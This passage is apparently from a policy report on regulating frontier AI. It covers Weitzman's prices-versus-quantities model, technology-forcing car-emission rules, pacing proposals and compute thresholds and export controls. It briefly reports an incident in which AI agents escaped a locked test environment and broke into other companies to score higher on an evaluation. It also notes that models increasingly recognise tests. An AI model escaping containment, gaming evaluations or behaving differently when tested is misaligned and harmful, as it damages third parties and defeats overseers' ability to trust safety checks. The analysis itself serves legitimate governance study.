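If the regulator knew everything, the choice between a tax and a limit wouldn't matter, because for any limit, some tax would lead to the same amount of pollution. Weitzman also argues that a regulator needs the same facts to set the right tax as to set the right limit, so Hayek's point about scattered knowledge doesn't by itself favour taxes. The two differ only because the regulator has to choose without knowing the true costs and then can't revise the decision for a while.

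### The advantage of prices

In Weitzman's basic model, one company produces an amount *q* of something good, such as clean air. For AI, *q* could be an amount of safety. The benefit to society is *B*(*q*) and the cost is *C*(*q*). If the regulator orders a quantity, the company delivers it even if doing so costs more than expected. If the regulator sets a price per unit, the company keeps producing until one more unit would cost more than the price. It delivers less when costs are high and more when they are low.

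The advantage of prices over quantities is

Δ = σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

- Δ is the expected benefit minus cost under the best price, less the same figure under the best quantity. Prices are better if it is positive.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. It measures how wrong the regulator's estimate of that cost is likely to be.
- *B*″ is the rate at which the value of one more unit changes as *q* rises. It is negative because extra units are worth less and less.
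- *C*″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with *q*. It is positive.

The formula combines two effects. When marginal cost is higher than expected by some amount, a company facing a price cuts its output by that amount divided by *C*″. This adjustment saves σ²/(2*C*″) on average compared with a fixed order. But output now varies, which reduces the benefit to society by −*B*″σ²/(2*C*″²) on average, because falling short of the target loses more benefit than exceeding it by the same amount adds. Δ is the saving minus this loss. The table shows both effects when σ² = 4 and *C*″ = 1.

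| | *B*″ = −0.2 | *B*″ = −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from adjusting to costs | 2 | 2 |
| Loss from variable output | 0.4 | 10 |
| Δ | +1.6 | −8 |
| Better instrument | Price | Fixed quantity |

### Why steep damage favours a limit

Catastrophic harm usually resembles the right-hand column. Suppose a certain amount of customer screening is just enough to stop a terrorist group from getting useful help from a model. Slightly less screening could lead to very many deaths, while slightly more would add little protection. Weitzman's own example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. It is better to order that number than to offer a price for flights, which could bring too few, which would be a disaster, or far more than needed.

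The case for a limit is even stronger if safety tends to be expensive when it is most valuable. A company facing a price does less safety work when the cost of that work rises, and Weitzman shows that this weakens the case for prices if the benefits rise at the same time. A sudden jump in a model's abilities could easily raise both costs and benefits, since it would make safety work harder and the model more dangerous.

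Prices work better when there are many companies, because the companies' errors partly cancel out and those with the lowest costs produce the most. With the numbers in the right-hand column, six companies with unrelated costs would be enough to make a price the better choice. But if their costs rise and fall together, they behave like a single company however many there are. Frontier AI has only a few developers, and they train similar models on similar chips, so the single-company formula is probably close enough.

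The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the formula assumes smooth curves and fairly small errors about cost, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate *B*″ for a catastrophe that has never happened. The direction of the result is more useful. Weitzman points out that prices can be disastrously worse than quantities in many more circumstances than they can be greatly better, so a planner unsure about the curves has a reason to prefer the quantity.

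### The quantity has to be measurable

Ordering a company to produce a certain amount of safety achieves little if nobody can measure how much it has produced. Weitzman's model doesn't include measurement error, but it is easy to add. Suppose a test measures *q* with a random error, and the company adjusts until the test shows the required figure. The true amount then misses the target by the size of the error. If the error has variance τ², the expected loss is (*C*″ − *B*″)τ²/2, which is 3τ² in the right-hand column. Once a typical error is larger than about 1.6 units, this loss exceeds 8 and the limit is worse than the price.

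Random measurement errors do less damage to a price than to a limit, because they average out in what the company earns. Deliberate cheating defeats both, since the company can fake a reading to earn money as easily as to meet a limit. Liability instead puts a price on harm, which is often easier to observe than safety, but only after it has occurred.

Weitzman gives the example of open-pit mines, which leak pollutants into the ground in amounts nobody can measure. Checking whether a mine has installed a particular anti-pollution technology is fairly easy, so the regulator should set a condition, even if damage rises steeply enough to favour a limit in theory. Weitzman also notes that a pass-fail test may be cheaper than continuous measurement. This favours limits, because the regulator only needs to know whether a company has reached the limit.

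### Targets that nobody can meet yet

Weitzman takes the available technology as given, but a government may want to change it. In 1970, the United States Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. It also required 1976 models to emit 90% less nitrogen oxides than 1971 models. No manufacturer could meet these limits in an ordinary car. Economists call such a policy technology-forcing, because companies have to invent something to comply.

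The targets came into force late. The Act let the Environmental Protection Agency postpone each deadline by a year if the technology wasn't available. The agency refused in 1972, but the next year a federal appeals court, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, told it to reconsider. The court thought that wrongly holding companies to the deadline could do more damage than wrongly giving them an extra year. The agency then granted the delay and set weaker interim limits, and Congress postponed the targets again in 1974 and 1977. New cars had to meet the original hydrocarbon limit from 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit from 1981. Congress also relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The original figure became a national standard only in the 1990s.

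Even the interim limits changed cars a great deal. Most American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. The idea was about two decades old, but lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so the agency required large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel. Engineers at the glass company Corning developed a ceramic honeycomb that exposed the exhaust to much more of the catalyst. By the early 1980s, most new cars had a converter that also dealt with nitrogen oxides, along with a sensor that kept the mixture of fuel and air within the narrow range the converter needed. Honda met the 1975 limits with a new engine and no converter, an approach that a rule requiring converters would have discouraged.

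The delays show that a fixed quantity is less fixed in practice than in Weitzman's model. When meeting the target proved expensive, the government postponed it. The law therefore worked somewhat like a price, since the air ended up less clean when costs were higher.

For a safety target to have the same effect on AI, regulators would need something like the official car test, in which a laboratory drives a car through a set cycle and measures grams of pollutant per mile. Hadfield's biorisk outcome has no such test. Uplift studies test volunteers, and someone has to infer from their results what a real terrorist group could do. Even the car test could be cheated. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official tests and reduced emissions only while they were running. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, perhaps without their developers intending it.

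A target would also work only if money and effort could produce a solution in time. Carmakers in 1970 knew roughly how a catalyst worked. Developers can already filter training data and block dangerous requests, so a target for biological misuse might well improve both. It is less clear that a deadline would produce a reliable way to make a highly capable model share its developer's goals, because researchers disagree about what a solution would look like.

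Companies would also have to believe that the penalty would be enforced. The United States was never likely to close its car industry in 1975, and the manufacturers knew it. Blocking a new AI model is a more believable penalty, because the developer can go on selling the old one. Finally, the public could survive a few more years of smog while Congress postponed its deadlines. If the danger is a catastrophe, however, the law should forbid release until the developer meets the target, rather than set a date for meeting it.

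### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Every rule about a new technology faces what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and by the time the evidence of harm to children was strong, engines and refineries had been built around it. The United States finished removing lead from fuel for ordinary cars only in 1996.

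Collingridge recommended decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, because he didn't think better forecasts would solve the problem. For instance, if a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, but it can't recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. By his reasoning, a government that can't tell whether a model is dangerous should care a lot about how a company releases it.

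Adam Thierer draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same ignorance. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop a technology must first show that it would cause serious harm. He argues that early rules are based on guesses, and that what they prevent is hard to see because people don't miss products that were never made. He thinks courts and later laws can deal with many of the harms that occur. He credits the growth of the internet in the United States largely to the government's decision in the 1990s not to require permission.

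Delay does harm in AI too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a leading advocate of slowing down, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Delaying medical AI would cause more deaths of this kind. But Thierer's argument relies on being able to correct mistakes afterwards, and he allows precaution when a harm would be immediate, irreversible or catastrophic. People who accept his default can therefore still disagree about whether frontier AI is an exception.

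Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, model this trade-off in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, each sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be dangerous, and people learn over time whether it is. If a disaster reveals the danger, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back, so they go on causing damage.

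Waiting is valuable in this model because it brings evidence while the old technology stays in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous one has a 20% chance of causing a visible disaster each year. After five years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 25%, and after ten years to about 10%. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, typically slowly at first and then faster.

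Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, because a sector that can't switch back is then stuck with an increasingly harmful technology. Companies adopt too fast if they don't bear all the damage. A single tax on use across the economy helps but generally isn't enough, because risks differ between sectors, and a tax high enough for use in power grids would be far too high for use in restaurant menus.

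The model concerns how quickly companies adopt a technology and treats its rate of improvement as outside anyone's control. Frontier AI can also do harm before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Slower adoption by banks and hospitals would not have prevented this.

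### Pace as a condition

A government can also set the pace of development directly. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* describes pacing as intentionally slowing the development of AI capabilities to allow time for precautions, such as better security around biology laboratories. A limit on pace is a condition, because a developer can comply with it and still produce a dangerous model.

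Most of the recent debate concerns AI that helps build better AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says this hasn't happened yet.

Earlier proposals mostly concerned pauses. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause together if evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Unlike such a pause, a speed limit applies even when evaluations miss the danger.

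In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need, but they didn't ask for a slowdown itself. The signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

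Developers deciding how fast to move face a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer it if all of them slowed down than if none did, but each does best if only its rivals slow down. A price on speed might slow them all somewhat, but no developer could be sure how much the others would slow. Under a limit, each developer knows what the others may do, and Weitzman thought quantities were the better signal wherever people need to coordinate closely.

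In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI took a stronger position. They wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was likely the only mechanism able to prevent a catastrophe. The claim is more striking because they had passed other kinds of laws, though a letter can't establish it.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in the same month. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the July incident showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan has three steps:

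1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step. The second needs government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult, presumably due to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

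Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models then were too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. In his view, current models do show them, so researchers could use an extra year or two to study them and greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Collingridge's early stage is a poor time to slow down, and the best time is when models are capable enough to study but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That period may be hard to recognise while it lasts.

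### Objections to slowing down

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump rejected it, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance.

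Trump's objection is strongest against a long slowdown by one country. If the United States is a year ahead, it can lose a few months and stay ahead, but it can't spend five years on safety research unless China slows down too. Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants restrictions on chip exports and better protection against model theft to preserve the lead. These measures would give American companies more time, but they make it easier for the Chinese government to see pacing as a way to keep China behind, which could make the third step harder.

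Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a different objection. ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. This shows that companies sometimes slow down without a rule. But they may not do so when they would lose their competitive position by waiting, and the least careful company may not do so at all, even though a single careless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

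### Proposals since November

Two companies have since made more specific proposals. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text or code, with lower scores being better. Developers would agree not to go below a common limit until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on the company's main test set. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

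Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a safety metric is an attempt to find the measurable quantity that Weitzman's model needs. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists serious weaknesses from Pachocki's own post. Developers use different test data, so their scores aren't comparable. Letting a model reason at length before answering also makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something much more powerful. Perplexity also measures capability, so a good score isn't evidence of safety.

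On 30 November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One would make companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to develop later ones. Another, as Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and, according to Gangwar's *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026), will use a 14-day waiting period of its own.

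| Proposal | What it holds back | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | One company's next training run | At least six weeks |
| Waiting period | Use of a much more capable model in AI research | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Capability thresholds | Training or deployment beyond a stated capability | Matching improvements in safety and security |
| Perplexity limits | Development beyond a stated score | A milestone in monitoring AI behaviour |

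Anthropic's delay and the waiting period can end on schedule even if nobody has learned anything, so they are purely conditions. Capability thresholds and perplexity limits work like if-then commitments. They can stop a developer as long as safety lags behind capability, but only if someone can measure both.

The fixed delays may also delay AI progress by less than they appear to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. A 14-day period kept in place throughout would postpone it by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because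 the company's other research continues. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low.

Lifland thinks capability thresholds are less promising than caps on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China, and to resume slowly only if the negotiations fail. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would make a large difference, and Lifland doesn't think researchers are that close.

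## Compute controls

The cap Lifland wants is one of the strictest ways to govern AI through compute. Compute appeals to regulators because it comes from chips that somebody has to make, sell, install and cool. Governments already control it in several milder ways.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can pass on a copy and keep the original. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute differs in four ways.

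Compute is detectable, because a large training run takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre with a large power supply. It is excludable, meaning that a supplier can deny it to a particular buyer. Officials can quantify it by counting chips and looking up their specifications. Very few companies can produce the most advanced chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), which do most AI training.

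A finished model is much harder to control because its weights are a file that can be copied and run on relatively few chips in a place nobody is watching. The developer may publish the file, or someone may steal it. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules about how people use models can't prevent the worst harms by themselves, so governments also have to act during development. They don't think compute controls are enough either, and they warn that these controls can threaten privacy and concentrate power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing.

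### Four uses of compute

A government can impose other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, on developers that use more than a set amount of compute. Developers can calculate their own compute use, so the government only has to check doubtful cases.

A government can also make reporting compute a requirement in itself. President Biden's order, since repealed, required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation for two American research institutes, suggest that companies renting out very large amounts of compute should have to know their customers,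 as banks do, and ask how they plan to use the compute.

Governments can deny chips to some buyers without knowing anything about any AI model. This works only if they have power over the suppliers and can tell who the real buyers are.

Finally, a government or a group of governments can cap the compute that anyone may use for a training run. Unlike a trigger, a cap stops even a developer who is willing to accept every duty. Enforcing a cap also requires the most information, because one hidden data centre could defeat it.

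A compute threshold set too low does more damage as a cap than as a trigger for further requirements, because a cap prevents anyone from training some harmless models, while a trigger only adds paperwork for their developers.

### Estimating a training run

The usual formula for the size of a run is

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

- *N* is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each piece of text. Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time.
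- *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word.
- The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The model needs one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as many operations again.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters on 3 × 10¹³ tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and just below the American ones.

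| Law | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | In force | Above |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | In force | Below |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Below |

The European Union presumes that a model trained with more compute than its threshold poses systemic risk, although the developer can contest this. California applies its heaviest duties only to developers that exceed its compute threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

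The example is close enough to 10²⁶ FLOP that the result depends on what counts as training. The formula covers only pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding good answers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers put this later training at 10 to 20% of the total and expect its share to grow. If it is 15% here, the total is about 1.06 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model is covered because California's law counts later training by the developer.

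It is less clear whether a regulator should count the compute used to generate training data. Developers increasingly train on text that another model has written. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters would use about 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10¹³ tokens. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the same work twice if a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could answer these questions differently, so a model could be regulated in one state but not the other.

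Developers have a reason to count compute in whichever way keeps them below the threshold. Toner and Fist compare this with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Clear counting rules would help, but regulators would have to keep revising them as training methods changed.

### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

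Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Most of the bill's supporters treated the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. No research had found that models above it were particularly likely to cause a catastrophe.

Even a threshold that starts in the right place doesn't stay there. Suppose that some dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. Better algorithms and data will let other developers reproduce it with less. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed after *t* years is 10²⁶/*g*ᵗ, which falls to 10²⁵ when

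*t* = log 10 / log *g*.

| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10²² |

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, which is close to the lowest rate in the table. The rate is uncertain and may differ between capabilities, but even at the lowest rate, about two years after a threshold is set, developers could match the performance of a model at the threshold with a tenth of the compute.

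How a legislature should respond depends on the threshold's purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier AI": models at the current cutting edge, and models above some fixed level of risk. A threshold meant to pick out the cutting edge has to rise as developers use more compute, or it will cover a growing number of ordinary models. A threshold meant to catch a fixed level of risk has to fall, because reaching that level takes less compute over time. A single threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. Toner and Fist think targeting the cutting edge is more feasible, and it suits a law meant mainly to find out what the newest models can do. A law aimed at the biorisk outcome needs a threshold tied to a fixed level of risk.

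Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, reasons at length before it answers, and it does better on many tasks when it has more time. A threshold based on training compute ignores inference compute, which is the computation a model performs while answering. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable.

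Distillation makes training compute an even less reliable measure of a model's abilities. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up some of the large one's abilities with relatively little compute. Training a small model with 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 10¹³ tokens would take only 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of the European threshold. A law could add the large model's compute to the small model's, but it would then cover many small models that had learned nothing dangerous.

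### American chip export controls

Among compute controls, governments have gone furthest in denying access to chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and widened the restrictions several times. By autumn 2026, exporters needed a licence to send such chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also needed one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips were going.

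Those companies could still rent chips in third countries. BIS had advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

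A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from those countries. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and operated as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, the rule treats the supplier as knowing that it needs a licence. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

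The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that in practice, 750 chips perform about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day.

| Size of run | Time on 750 chips |
|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 4 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 1 year |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10 years |

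The limit is therefore low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model on a single rented cluster without a licence. It still allows distillation, small specialised models and a good deal of inference.

The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will pass chips on. Most buyers with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt. Data centres may also exceed the limit without a licence if they provide the compute only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

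It is too early to tell how strict these controls will be. BIS will review applications from data centres case by case, but Legal 500 notes that the agency hasn't said what factors it will consider. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority to regulate chip rentals abroad, since the agency had supported a bill to extend its powers. A court could decide that BIS needed the bill to regulate these rentals.

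The controls aren't a complete ban either. China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was building its own chips, and that China was probably many years behind. If he is right about how far behind it is, the controls may be gaining time. But they also give China a stronger reason to build a supply chain that the United States can't interrupt. Such a supply chain would weaken the fourth of the properties that make compute governable.

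### Could anyone verify an international cap?

Export controls restrict some countries, whereas an international cap would restrict everyone, including the United States. Sastry and colleagues describe several technical ways to enforce such a cap. Manufacturers could limit how fast chips exchange data with each other, so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large run. Chips could include a mechanism that lets a regulator restrict them remotely. Runs above a certain size could require the consent of several parties. An international register would track the chips' locations, and monitoring software might confirm what kind of work they were doing without revealing trade secrets. Some of these ideas still need basic research, and Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

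Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science now at the Hoover Institution, doubts that any such system could work. His main comparison in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) is with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants and account for uranium, and even a biological weapons programme may leave traces, such as an order for a dangerous DNA sequence. Koonin thinks AI development leaves nothing comparable. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented chips looks the same from outside as running a weather forecast, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

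His example is smaller than the runs a cap would normally target. If the developer used 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens, training would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is harder to hide. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 32,000 H100s at the same 40% rate, and the chips alone would draw over 20 megawatts. Inspectors could find a building like that, but they would still have to work out what the chips were doing.

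Koonin's objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve. To keep the same capability out of reach while efficiency improves sixfold a year, governments would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. A 90-day run of that size needs only about 900 chips, which draw well under a megawatt. Inspectors would have far more sites to check, many of them unrelated to frontier AI. A cap is therefore easiest to verify in its first few years and may be most useful as a temporary measure while something else is prepared.

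Koonin also expects governments to cheat. He points to climate agreements, which countries have often broken once the costs became visible, and argues that AI brings military advantages as well as economic ones. Open societies would comply openly, while authoritarian governments could comply only when it suited them. The risk of cheating is a good reason to reject a cap without inspections, but it doesn't show that inspections are impossible, since countries that distrust each other have agreed to count missiles.

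The political conditions for a cap are currently poor. The understanding between President Trump and President Xi that Bessent described in November 2026 requires human involvement in major military operations, and Bessent said it wouldn't affect the competition over AI. An agreement on compute would also require Washington to ask for access to Chinese data centres while trying to keep its best chips out of them.

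Koonin prefers narrower agreements, such as one against using AI to design biological or chemical weapons. He would model them on the screening of synthetic DNA orders, in which companies check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. This doesn't require knowing who trained which model. But he acknowledges that AI could help people design dangerous sequences that the screening would miss.

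### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would keep a trigger but base it on a fact about the company rather than on compute. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the figure is only an illustration and that a law could use spending on compute instead.

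Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker is unlikely to make it more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug separately. A bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight through bad management, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because models change constantly and a fault in one can spread to others that the company is building.

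A trigger based on the company would cover both o1 and o1-mini, whatever their training compute. It would also cover dangers that no single model poses. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a very capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has such information. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but together they could be, and a rule applied to each model separately could miss that danger.

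Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would reward developers for not testing for them, since a company that never tested its model would never find out that the law applied. A trigger based on spending doesn't create this incentive.

A spending trigger has other problems, though. A developer spending just under $1 billion could build a dangerous model if efficiency improves as quickly as the table above allows, and someone who modifies downloaded weights may spend almost nothing. Companies can also argue about which salaries and projects count as AI research, much as they can argue about which operations count as training. A spending trigger is simpler and should need less updating, so it is the better choice if the danger is likely to come from the handful of richest developers. Neither a spending trigger nor a high compute threshold will catch a small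 laboratory with an unusual model.

California already combines compute-based and entity-based triggers, using compute to identify frontier models and revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. An entity-based trigger can replace only one of the four uses of compute. It can't restrict access to chips or limit the size of a training run.

### Compute and the biorisk outcome

Compute controls can't determine whether a model meets Hadfield's biorisk outcome. Suppose two developers each train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One removes dangerous virology from its training data and trains the model to refuse requests for help with pathogens, and the other does neither. The second model could help a terrorist group far more than the first, but every compute rule treats them the same way.

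Compute rules do help a government identify which developers to question. If only a few companies can carry out training runs of this size, officials can concentrate on them and find out which of them filtered their data. Denying chips also reduces the number of developers who could make a mistake. For illustration, suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of releasing a model that breaches the biorisk outcome. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one breach is 64%. With five, it falls to 23%, although each remaining developer is no more careful than before.

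Controls can also delay a dangerous capability. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer limited to 10²⁵ FLOP has to wait about 1.3 years to reproduce a capability that first took 10²⁶. The delay reduces the danger only if governments use the time to prepare, for example by improving DNA screening or stockpiling vaccines.

Even this delay may not apply to specialised biology models. Biden's order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller size. The 750 chips that a restricted company may rent without a licence could complete a training run at that threshold in about four days.

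Compute controls are weakest once a dangerous model's weights are public. A terrorist group could then run a copy without training anything, on far fewer chips than any of these thresholds cover. The new American rule formally removed an export control on certain model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, and enforcing it couldn't have recalled weights that were already published.

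## Disclosure and registration

A government can't tell from compute figures whether a developer has removed dangerous virology from its training data, but it can require the developer to disclose this as a further condition.

### How a report could lead to a safer model

Suppose a developer has to report that its new model gives good advice on growing a pathogen. The report makes nobody safer unless four things follow:

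1. Somebody outside the company receives it.
2. They understand it well enough to see the danger.
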